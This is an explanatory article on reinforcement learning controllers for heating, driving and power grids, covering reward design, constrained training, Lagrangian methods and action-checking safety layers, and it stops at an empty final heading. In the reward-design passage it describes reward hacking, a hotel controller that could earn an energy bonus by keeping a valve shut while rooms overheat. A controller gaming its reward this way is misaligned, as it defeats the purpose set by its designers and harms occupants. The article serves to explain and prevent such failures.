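# Reinforcement learning in self-driving cars, building heating and energy management, and how its safety requirements are met

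## How a reinforcement learning controller works, and what safety means in a car, a building and a grid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only measure of success. Engineers use it for control problems that require repeated decisions, such as how fast a car should go, how warm a building's heating water should be, or which power lines to switch. A conventional controller follows rules or equations written by an engineer, while a reinforcement learning controller follows a rule learned in training, usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can simply read it. Most of the difficulty in showing that such a controller is safe comes from having a learned rule that people can't easily inspect.

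### A thermostat that learns

A house with a heat pump might have a thermostat that learns. Every fifteen minutes, the thermostat reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the time and the electricity price. It then chooses a target temperature, called a setpoint, between 16 and 23 °C, and the heat pump's ordinary controls run the compressor to reach it. Fifteen minutes later, the thermostat receives one number, the reward, and the cycle repeats.

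The standard mathematical description of this loop is a Markov decision process, written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the house can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions, here the setpoints. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the house moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the trained rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

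Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, set out a typical reward for heating and cooling. For a single room it comes to

$$r = -\left(w_E\, c\, P_{el}\, \Delta t + w_C\, d\right)$$

where $c$ is the electricity price, $P_{el}$ the electric power, $\Delta t$ the time step and $d$ the number of degrees by which the room lies outside its comfort band. The weights $w_E$ and $w_C$ fix how much a degree of discomfort counts against a cent of electricity. Suppose the heat pump draws 2 kW for a quarter of an hour at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which costs 15 cents, and the room sits half a degree too cold. With $w_E = 1$ and $w_C = 40$, the reward is −(15 + 20) = −35.

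Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on, and the objective is its expected value under the policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

How far ahead a controller looks depends on its time step as well as its discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward loses half its weight after about 34 steps, which is 17 seconds for a controller that acts twice a second and nearly three hours for one that acts every five minutes.

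The value function $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onward. Its companion $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and following the policy from then on. These functions explain why a learning thermostat would heat the house before anyone gets up. Heating at half past five lowers the reward for that step, but the house is warm at seven, so $Q$ for heating is higher than $Q$ for waiting. One classic method, Q-learning, estimates these numbers from experience:

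$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

If the old estimate is −300, the reward −35 and the best estimate for the next state −250, the target is −35 + 0.98 × (−250) = −280. A learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 moves the estimate to −298. Much of the field trains its controllers roughly this way, repeating the update many times and using a neural network instead of a table of numbers. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a valve position, engineers more often train a second network to output the action and use the value estimate to correct that network. This method is called actor–critic.

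Real houses fit the description only approximately. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, but a house's walls store heat that no sensor measures. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that designers usually compensate by adding past measurements, calendar information and forecasts to the inputs. Slow wear is harder to compensate for. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of a pump that loses efficiency, so that the same command gradually produces a different result.

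The expectation in the objective matters more for safety than anything else in these formulas. Suppose an action saves one cent every time but, once in a million times, causes damage that counts as 100,000 cents in the reward. The expected damage is a tenth of a cent, so training favours the action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) likewise criticises standard algorithms for giving no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially under rare disturbances. Engineers therefore add constraints, which are limits that must hold whatever the reward. They build these into training or into a safety layer that checks each command before it reaches the equipment.

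### Four sources of danger

The controller has to explore, trying actions to find out what they do. The learning thermostat, for example, might cut the heating on a January night to measure how quickly the house cools. Avoiding harmful experiments is called "safe exploration", and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. A bad experiment in a simulator does no harm, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a real system has no separate copy for training, so the policy has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. Forbidding experiments also limits what the controller can learn, because the resulting records cover only a small part of what could happen. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues,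 2025) describes the usual compromise for buildings, which is to learn from past data first and then refine the policy in operation.

A wrong reward is dangerous even when training works perfectly. If each extra degree of warmth costs about one cent per quarter-hour but the designer sets the comfort weight at half a cent per degree, the policy with the highest return leaves the heating off all winter. Amodei and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for solutions that maximise the written objective but defeat its purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. By that definition, most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed a cooling controller for hotels and decided against any bonus for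 using less energy than a target, because the controller could earn it by keeping a valve shut while the rooms overheated. The practical precaution is to log the quantities people care about, such as room temperatures and energy bills, separately from the reward, so that designers can at least see when the reward rises while comfort falls.

A different kind of failure, which researchers call distributional shift, occurs when conditions differ from the training data. If the thermostat is trained on three mild winters and then faces a week at −20 °C, the network will still output a setpoint, with no warning that the conditions are outside its experience. Amodei and colleagues identify this lack of warning as part of the danger. A new tenant or a replaced boiler can have the same effect as extreme cold, so a policy that was right on its first day can run into this problem later even if its code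 never changes.

Engineers train the policy in one decision process, the simulator, and run it in another, the real system, so the simulation gap exists from the first day. The resulting loss in performance is the difference in expected return, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the causes by the part of the process that differs: what the sensors report, what a command does, how the state evolves, or what the reward measures. Differences in the reward are easy to overlook. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose simulator counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The same work notes that any gap grows in closed loop, where the controller's actions change what it observes next. If the simulated house loses heat too slowly, the real one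 is colder than expected at seven, and the policy must then act in conditions that were rare in its training.

### What "deployed" can mean

People use the phrase "deployed reinforcement learning" for at least four arrangements, and those four dangers weigh differently in each.

In the simplest approach, engineers train a policy in simulation and freeze its parameters before putting it into service. The controller then runs the same policy that passed the tests and does not try exploratory actions on real equipment. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the simulator. A frozen policy also cannot adjust to changes such as a worn pump, so someone has to notice when it no longer suits the equipment.

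Other controllers retrain on data from the real system they control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a basic cycle in which a policy is trained on the old controller's logs, then run to collect data for training the next policy. One version of Ali and colleagues' hotel controller does this every night. Because the data come from the real building instead of a simulator, this removes much of the simulation gap. But every update produces a new controller, which earlier approval does not automatically cover. The more a new policy differs from the one that produced the logs, the harder it also is to estimate its behavior from them. Violations of safety limits tend to be very rare in such logs, so the logs contain the least data on the cases that matter most.

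Sometimes the policy only recommends a setpoint and a person decides whether to enter it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention this arrangement for building owners whose rules restrict automated control. Amodei and colleagues judged that systems that only make recommendations usually have less potential for harm than systems in direct control. That seems right as long as the operator has the time and the grounds to refuse, though an operator who has accepted many sensible recommendations may not check the next one carefully. By contrast, a policy that sends setpoints straight to the building's management system has direct control, even though older control loops still move the valves.

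In the fourth arrangement, which is common in driving research, engineers first train a model to imitate recorded expert driving, then use reinforcement learning only to fine-tune it. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the reason for fine-tuning: imitation confines a model to behaviour that someone has demonstrated, while a reward can score the driving itself. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) fine-tunes the model in reconstructed scenes, away from the road, and adds a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the imitation-trained one. The penalty limits how much a bad reward can change the policy, but it limits improvement equally. Flaws in the demonstrated driving can also remain. Each simulated scene lasts two seconds, so the method does not directly penalise a manoeuvre that causes trouble in the third second.

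Working systems mix these arrangements. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company runs reinforcement learning inside its simulator, feeds lessons from real driving back into training, and releases an update only after its safety review. By contrast, Ali and colleagues list their own system in a table's "Deployed" column as shadow mode on 104 units, and they state openly that the software logs its commands but nothing carries them out. Deployment is uncommon in buildings even under a loose definition. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies had reached a real building.

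### Three settings, three ideas of safety

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several definitions of safety, two of which are useful for machines. The first counts a controller as safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. The second requires reversibility, meaning that the controller can always get back from any state its actions lead to. A collision fails both tests, while a house that has cooled to 17 °C passes the second but may fail the first.

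| | Car | Building | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy controls | Speed, steering or a planned path | Room, air or water setpoints, sometimes valves | Line switching, generator output, batteries, flexible demand |
| Time between decisions | Tenths of a second | Minutes to an hour | Minutes to an hour |
| Worst outcome | Deaths in a collision | Damaged equipment, or rooms dangerously hot or cold | A national blackout |
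| How fast harm arrives | About a second | Hours for room temperature, minutes for some equipment | Seconds to minutes once failures cascade |
| What it can fall back on | An attentive driver, or a stopping manoeuvre by the car itself | The old thermostat or rule-based controller | Operators, protection equipment, automatic disconnection of customers |

The second and fourth rows together show how many chances a controller gets to correct a mistake. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues works on a five-minute cycle. If a room takes an hour to drift out of its comfort band, the controller has a dozen decisions in which to detect and correct the drift. In *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a driving challenge, the policy acts twice a second inside a simulator that runs at ten steps a second. A car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres between decisions, so an emergency may leave time for two or three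 decisions.

On a grid, a learned controller may have no chance to act before a failure spreads. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal followed fast voltage rises and cascading disconnections of power plants, according to the expert report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators. The expert panel attributed it to a systemic failure of voltage management. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off all of the load in both countries, and that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A learned controller on a five-minute cycle could easily have made no decision during the collapse. It could help only beforehand, by keeping the grid well away from its limits. Automatic equipment has to provide the fast defence, and it can fail as well. Carbon Brief's *What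 we do and do not know about the blackout* describes the frequency falling to 48 hertz, the level at which automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to save the rest, but the whole system still went down.

Buildings have by far the easiest fallback, because operators can switch off the learning thermostat and return to the ordinary one before anyone knows what went wrong. The ordinary thermostat still needs a working sensor, and someone has to clear any setpoint the policy left behind, such as 16 °C. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue, however, that designers should not explicitly rely on a fallback controller, since the policy itself ought to respect the limits.

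A car at speed has no fallback this simple, because cutting the power or braking to a halt in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that physical AI has no "reboot or reload or refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require makers to show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT, if the system asks a human to take over and nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "Mitigated Risk Condition", a safe and controlled state. The fallback therefore has to be a driving system too, able to find a gap, steer into it and brake without being hit from behind.

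## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint and training to meet it

A landlord who installs a learning thermostat might tell its designer only that the flat must not be cold. Training requires something measurable, so the designer might set a minimum of 19 °C while someone is at home. The designer must then decide how to count the times when the flat is colder than that. Counting hours treats 18.9 °C and 12 °C alike. A degree-hour is one degree below the minimum for one hour, so three hours at 17 °C count as six degree-hours. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, chose this unit because it measures depth as well as duration.

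### Four ways to write "not cold"

The simplest way to include a safety requirement in training is to add a penalty to the reward, like the comfort weight in the thermostat's reward formula. A penalty permits any amount of cold if the electricity saved is worth more. Someone therefore has to set an exchange rate between cold and money, usually the engineer, by trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.

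A limit on average violation lets the policy break the temperature bounds by a set amount, for example one degree-hour a day on average. The policy may use all of this allowance, even for trivial savings, but may not exceed it however expensive electricity becomes. A resident can choose the number without knowing what a reward function is. Shi and Jones give the choice to whoever is responsible for the building's operating limits, which in a larger building means the operations team. Getting a usable number from a facility manager takes work, though.

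Gu and colleagues also list a probabilistic form, $P(\sum_t c_t \geq \eta) \leq b$, where $c_t$ is the violation in step $t$. For example, it might require that no more than 5% of days have three or more degree-hours of cold. Someone who knows how cold affects the people in the flat should choose $\eta$ and $b$. The constraint doesn't limit how far a day can exceed the threshold, so a day with four degree-hours counts the same as one with forty.

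The strictest version of the constraint requires a room temperature of at least 19 °C at every reading. The designer only has to choose the minimum, but no controller can guarantee it. If the flat is at 17 °C when the controller starts, or a tenant opens a window in January, the next reading will be too low whatever the heat pump does. A minimum room temperature is an observation constraint, a limit on a future measurement that the controller can only predict. A ban on setpoints below 16 °C is an action constraint, which software can enforce exactly before it sends the command.

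### Training under a budget

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the budget. Its standard description is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions and limits to the decision process of states, actions and rewards. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, with a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \leq d$$

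The cost $c_t$ is separate from the reward, so a change in the electricity price no longer changes how much cold the policy may allow. Discounting makes the budget $d$ hard to interpret, however. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per quarter-hour, the discount weights add up to 100 steps, or 25 hours, so one degree-hour a day corresponds to $d \approx 1.04$. Gu and colleagues also give a version that uses a plain average instead of a discounted sum, which is easier to explain to a landlord.

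The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

Each policy can be judged by the smallest value this expression takes as $\lambda$ varies. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers the value without limit. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the expression equals the ordinary return. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best policy that keeps to the budget.

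Lagrangian methods approximate this contest by taking turns. With $\lambda$ fixed, they improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r - \lambda c$. Then they measure the violation and adjust the multiplier. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a step downhill gives the update in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning:

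$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d),\; 0\right)$$

If the budget is 1 degree-hour a day, the measured violation is 3, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the current multiplier is 0.50, the new multiplier is 0.50 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.70. In the next round of training, each degree-hour of cold therefore reduces the reward by 0.70 instead of 0.50. If the retrained policy then produces only 0.4 degree-hours a day, the multiplier falls to 0.64. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. Once the multiplier settles, training is the same as with a penalty fixed at that value, so the method amounts to an automatic search for the penalty that just meets the budget.

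### Why the multiplier swings, and who is cold meanwhile

The multiplier often swings for a long time before it settles. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the swings to the update, which adds up violations over the course of training. Control engineers call this integral control, and it makes the multiplier lag the violation by a quarter of a cycle. The multiplier rises as long as the flat is over budget, so it peaks only when the violation has come back down to the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, and the next policies heat more than they need to. It then falls until the violation exceeds the budget again, so it is lowest when it needs to start rising.

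To stop the multiplier overshooting, Stooke and colleagues add one term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, so the multiplier responds before the total violation has built up. In Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises the idea with a controller that also estimates disturbances, and it too was tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give every state its own multiplier, which comes closer to enforcing a limit at every step. But the network makes the swings worse and can penalise safe states too heavily when they lie near dangerous ones, so the method needs an extra quadratic penalty to stabilise it.

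Even a well-damped multiplier leaves violations during training, because the method adjusts the multiplier in response to them. In the worked example, the multiplier rose only because the flat had already been too cold. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs assume a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many policies that exceed the constraint limit before the penalty takes full effect. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the policy at first followed electricity demand closely but broke its temperature limits, then came within them as the multipliers grew.

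One precaution is to start with a high multiplier. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on their simplest simulated tasks, which kept the policy within the limit but substantially reduced return in some cases. They also argue that a high initial value offers no lasting protection, because the policy may learn something new after the multiplier has come down. One of their four-legged robots stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its violations rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

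When a controller retrains in an occupied flat instead of a simulator, its early policies affect the tenants. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) addresses this by maximising $V_0 + \eta \sum_i \log V_i$, where $V_0$ is the return and each $V_i$ is the margin left before a limit. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin shrinks to zero, so a training run that takes small enough steps never crosses the limit. The step size is hard to tune, and the first policy must already be safe. Stooke and colleagues regard the need for a safe first policy as a problem for networks that start with random weights, but it is probably less of a problem in buildings, where a network could begin by imitating the old thermostat.

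### One very cold night

A policy can meet an average limit and still produce an unacceptably cold night. A limit of one degree-hour a day allows 30 in a 30-day month. Twenty-nine nights at 19 °C and one night with six hours at 14 °C add up to exactly 30. The formula also averages over weather, so mild weeks can make up for a cold snap, when letting the flat cool may save the most electricity. Hours when the home is empty lower the average further. In Shi and Jones's simulated house, the minimum drops to 16 °C while the family is out, and the running average falls during those hours because no violations are added.

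Shi and Jones offer a partial remedy. Their controller uses model predictive control instead of reinforcement learning, which means it repeatedly plans ahead with an explicit model of the house. It also tracks the budget over time. When the house has been warmer than the budget requires, the controller widens the permitted temperature band, and when the budget has been exceeded, it removes the extra width. A cap on the widening, 1 °C in simulation and 0.5 °C in a real house, protects against the one cold night by limiting how far the minimum can be relaxed, however large the surplus. The planner may still go below the relaxed minimum at a penalty.

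Shi and Jones tested the controller in an occupied Swiss home, in three runs of six days each. With violation budgets of 1.44, 2.88 and 4.80 degree-hours a day, the violations came to about 1.39, 2.67 and 2.73. About two-fifths of the loosest budget went unused because the weather was mild and the house cooled little, even with the heating nearly off for the last three days. The runs were short, and they draw no conclusion about energy from them because each had different weather. Still, the controller kept violations within budgets chosen in advance while people lived in the house, and most work on constrained reinforcement learning has no comparable test.

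### Limiting every update

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, to keep every policy close to the limit during training, where the multiplier method promises this only for the final one. After collecting data with the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for a better policy among those close to it, a neighbourhood called the trust region:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \leq d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \leq \delta$$

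The advantage $A = Q - V$ is the return gained by taking action $a$ instead of following the current policy, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ measures how much the action probabilities change. The middle condition predicts the new policy's violation from the old policy's data, which is reliable only when the policy changes little. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update, so it has no accumulated total to cause swings. If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the violation.

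The guarantee is a ceiling on the violation after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \leq d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $1400\,\epsilon_C$. If the new policy adds a hundredth of a degree-hour in the worst state, the formula guarantees only that the flat exceeds its budget of about one degree-hour by no more than 14, which is too loose to certify anything. The theorem also assumes that the software solves each update exactly, while the practical algorithm uses linear approximations and sampled data. Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin by penalizing the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

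CPO did better in their simulated robot tasks than its theorem guarantees, keeping violations near the limit while the Lagrangian method over- and under-corrected. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. CPO also limits the same average as the multiplier method, so it too permits a cold night as long as the average stays within the limit.

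Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace the average. Their objection is that expected cost doesn't show whether the current state is already leading to a violation. A car doing 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead it has not hit anything, but it will. Hao and colleagues train a network to estimate a risk value $F$ defined by

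$$F(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1 - s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')]$$

where $s(x)$ is zero in a safe state and approaches one as the violation grows, and $x'$ is the next state. $F$ is zero exactly when the policy will never break a limit from that state onward. Training then has two directions in which to change the policy, one that raises the return and one that lowers the risk. When they conflict, the method removes from each the part that works against the other and combines what remains.

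Hao and colleagues prove that each such update raises the return and lowers the risk if the gradients are exact, the objectives are smooth, the step is small enough and the two directions are not exact opposites. Real training estimates its gradients from samples, so the proof does not cover it directly. Under a further assumption, the method reaches nearly the lowest risk available to the policies it searches, which may still be above zero.

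In a simulated braking problem with 15 starting states, the new method's policy always stopped in time, at a cost averaging 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time from every state, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian, a common version of the multiplier method, failed to stop in time from at least one state. On a simulated navigation task called CarGoal, the new method's episode violation rate was 0.48%, against 47% for CPO and 48% for PPO-Lagrangian. Some of that gap probably comes from the measure, since a policy trained to keep its average violations within a budget can do so and still violate the constraint in many episodes. On another task, RacecarGoal, the new method had fewer violations than CPO (4.5% against 26%) but also a lower return.

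### Comfort as a constraint or as a cost

All these methods are based on the assumption that using a constraint is worth the extra effort. Liebeskind and colleagues tested that assumption in November 2026 by applying reinforcement learning and model predictive control to the same heating problem, writing comfort once as a constraint and once as part of the objective for each method. Earlier comparisons had used only one formulation per method, so nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the algorithm or from how comfort was formulated.

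The building was a simulated 192 m² house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. The controller set how hard the compressor worked every 15 minutes. The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C, and its width varied between episodes and was greater when the family was out. In the "soft" version, the controller minimised energy plus a weight $w$ times the degrees outside the band. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 with a predictive controller and two actor–critic learners, SAC and DDPG. By their definitions, a weight of 1 penalises one degree-hour outside the band as much as 4 kWh of electricity use for this house. In the "hard" version, the learners used a Lagrangian multiplier with a budget of zero and a cap of 100, and the predictive controller used a fixed weight of 1,000. They tuned every controller on separate weather periods, trained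 each learner five times, and averaged the results over three two-week test periods outside summer.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller supplied with the test house | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, soft, $w = 2$ | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, soft, $w = 2$ | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, soft, $w = 2$ | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Predictive control, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
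| SAC with multiplier, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG with multiplier, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, soft, $w = 100$ | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, soft, $w = 100$ | 2.83 | 5.2 |

Compared with the soft version at $w = 2$, the hard version used 7% more energy under predictive control and about 30% more under reinforcement learning. It reduced violations by 33% for predictive control, 43% for SAC and 11% for DDPG, though the DDPG reduction is well within the variation between training runs. Both constrained learners used 11 to 13% more energy than the ordinary controller but kept the house far more comfortable. The ordinary controller had no forecast of when the band would tighten, and half of its violations fell in the two hours after a change.

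None of the "hard" controllers kept the house inside the temperature band at all times, and none could have, because some test periods began outside the band and the house had no cooling to bring its temperature down. With a budget of zero, any violation raises the multiplier and nothing can lower it, so it reached the cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The constrained learners therefore ended up with a fixed penalty fifty times the largest weight in the soft tests, and the 30% figure depends on where Liebeskind and colleagues set the cap. A positive budget would have let the multiplier settle, but they didn't test one. The study therefore compares a penalty only with a budget of zero, not with one that allows some violation, such as one degree-hour a day.

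At the lowest weights, the optimal policy was never to heat, which left the house about seven degrees outside its temperature band on average. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of roughly 0.05 and 0.4. Above that, further improvements in comfort took steadily more energy. Scaled up to the whole house, avoiding one degree-hour outside the band took between 0.1 and 0.6 kWh in the useful range. Going from $w = 2$ to the hard constraint took 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided for predictive control, 25 for SAC and 75 for DDPG.

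The choice of algorithm mattered less. At $w = 2$ the three soft controllers were within about 2% of each other in energy use, although predictive control had half the violations. Predictive control did better in the two cold test periods and SAC did better in the mildest, but predictive control also had more information, including exact forecasts of the heat from occupants. It took four seconds to compute each step, compared with 22 microseconds for SAC, but this makes no practical difference when the controller acts every fifteen minutes.

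Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does, and that a published weight means little unless readers also know where it falls in the useful range. They do not conclude that either formulation is better overall. Their findings suggest that designers should try a range of weights before trying a different learning method. The evidence comes from one simulated house in one climate, with perfect forecasts, and forecast errors might affect the two formulations differently.

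### When a tuned penalty is enough

A penalty is a reasonable choice for this kind of problem. Training is simpler because there is no multiplier to oscillate and no second learning rate to choose. Unlike a budget, a dozen simulator runs with different penalty weights also show how much energy each extra degree-hour of comfort takes. A landlord who sees those figures may choose a better trade-off than one who has to set a budget in advance. In the Brussels house, raising the weight from about 0.4 to 2 cut the learners' violations by a factor of seven and increased energy use by 5 to 9%, a trade-off hardly anyone would have guessed beforehand.

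Shi and Jones object that a penalty weight tuned for one house or one winter can give a different amount of cold in the next. A designer with a thousand flats can't tune each one by hand. In some tasks, behaviour also doesn't change gradually with the weight. In one of Achiam and colleagues' robot tasks, a penalty of 1 led to massive violations, while with a penalty of 5 the robot avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. The power-plant controller with learned multipliers also broke its limits less than versions with fixed multipliers.

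A penalty suits comfort in a single building with a reliable simulator. A violation budget with a cap on how large each violation can be suits many buildings, or a resident who wants to set the limit. Neither is enough for a water pipe that must not freeze. A penalty lets the policy accept a burst pipe in exchange for enough reward elsewhere, and an average budget may allow one, so something outside the learned policy has to enforce that limit.

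## Checking each action before it reaches the equipment

Neither a penalty nor a budget can guarantee that a pipe never freezes, so engineers have to check what the trained policy does. At every step, a safety layer checks the policy's command in the current known state, then passes it on, changes it or replaces it. This is much less work than verifying the finished policy for every possible state, which engineers could do in principle. For a car, as Krasowski (2024) notes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, verifying the whole policy would mean listing every traffic situation, and each retraining would void the result.

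### From clipping to the nearest safe action

Clipping forces a command into a fixed range. If the learning thermostat sets a target of 26 °C and the permitted maximum is 23 °C, the layer sends 23 °C. This needs no model and always produces a command within the range, but it ignores the state of the equipment. It can't keep a battery from overcharging, for example, because the power a battery can safely take depends on how full it is.

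Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if a check has shown the action to be safe and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy charges a battery at 0, 2 or 4 kW with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If 4 kW is forbidden, the other two probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.6. The method needs a model quick enough to test every action at every step, and its guarantee reaches exactly as far as that test does. It suits short lists of choices, such as which power line to switch. Continuous commands are more awkward: the version that Krasowski and colleagues built for them works only if the safe range is a box with the same centre as the full range.

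For continuous commands, engineers more often use projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For example, suppose a 10 kWh battery holds 9 kWh and must not exceed 9.5 kWh. The policy's command is to charge at 4 kW for 15 minutes, which would add 1 kWh and bring the battery to 10 kWh. Only 0.5 kWh fits under the limit, so the safety layer reduces the command to 2 kW. It calculates the stored energy after each step with the model $E' = E + P\,\Delta t$, which adds charging power times duration to the current energy and ignores charging losses. If the model and the 9 kWh reading are both correct, the battery cannot exceed 9.5 kWh in this step.

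Few systems have so simple a model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, showed how to learn one from data, with data-centre cooling among the intended uses. Their network takes the state $s$ and outputs a sensitivity $g(s)$, the amount by which each unit of command moves the quantity to be limited. With $c$ as its present value and $C$ as the limit, the prediction for the next step is $c + g^\top a$. The nearest safe command then has a closed form:

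$$a^* = a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

For the battery, $g$ is 0.25 hours, so $\lambda = (1 + 9 - 9.5)/0.0625 = 8$ and the command is $4 - 8 \times 0.25 = 2$ kW, as before. The formula assumes at most one limit is active at a time.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two of them a ball chased a target inside a bounded region, and in the other two a spaceship steered between walls. They first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to train the sensitivity network, which needed only ten hidden neurons. With the layer on, none of the ten runs per task broke a limit. When they instead penalized the agent for approaching the boundary, some runs broke a limit at each of the six distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target.

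This result started a line of work, but the test conditions favoured the method. The layer began correcting 0.05 units before the real boundary, in a corridor one unit wide, to leave room for inertia. The random episodes used to train the network could end in a violation, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a data centre. Dalal and colleagues also chose systems in which a command's effect appears within a few steps.

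### When the next step is too late

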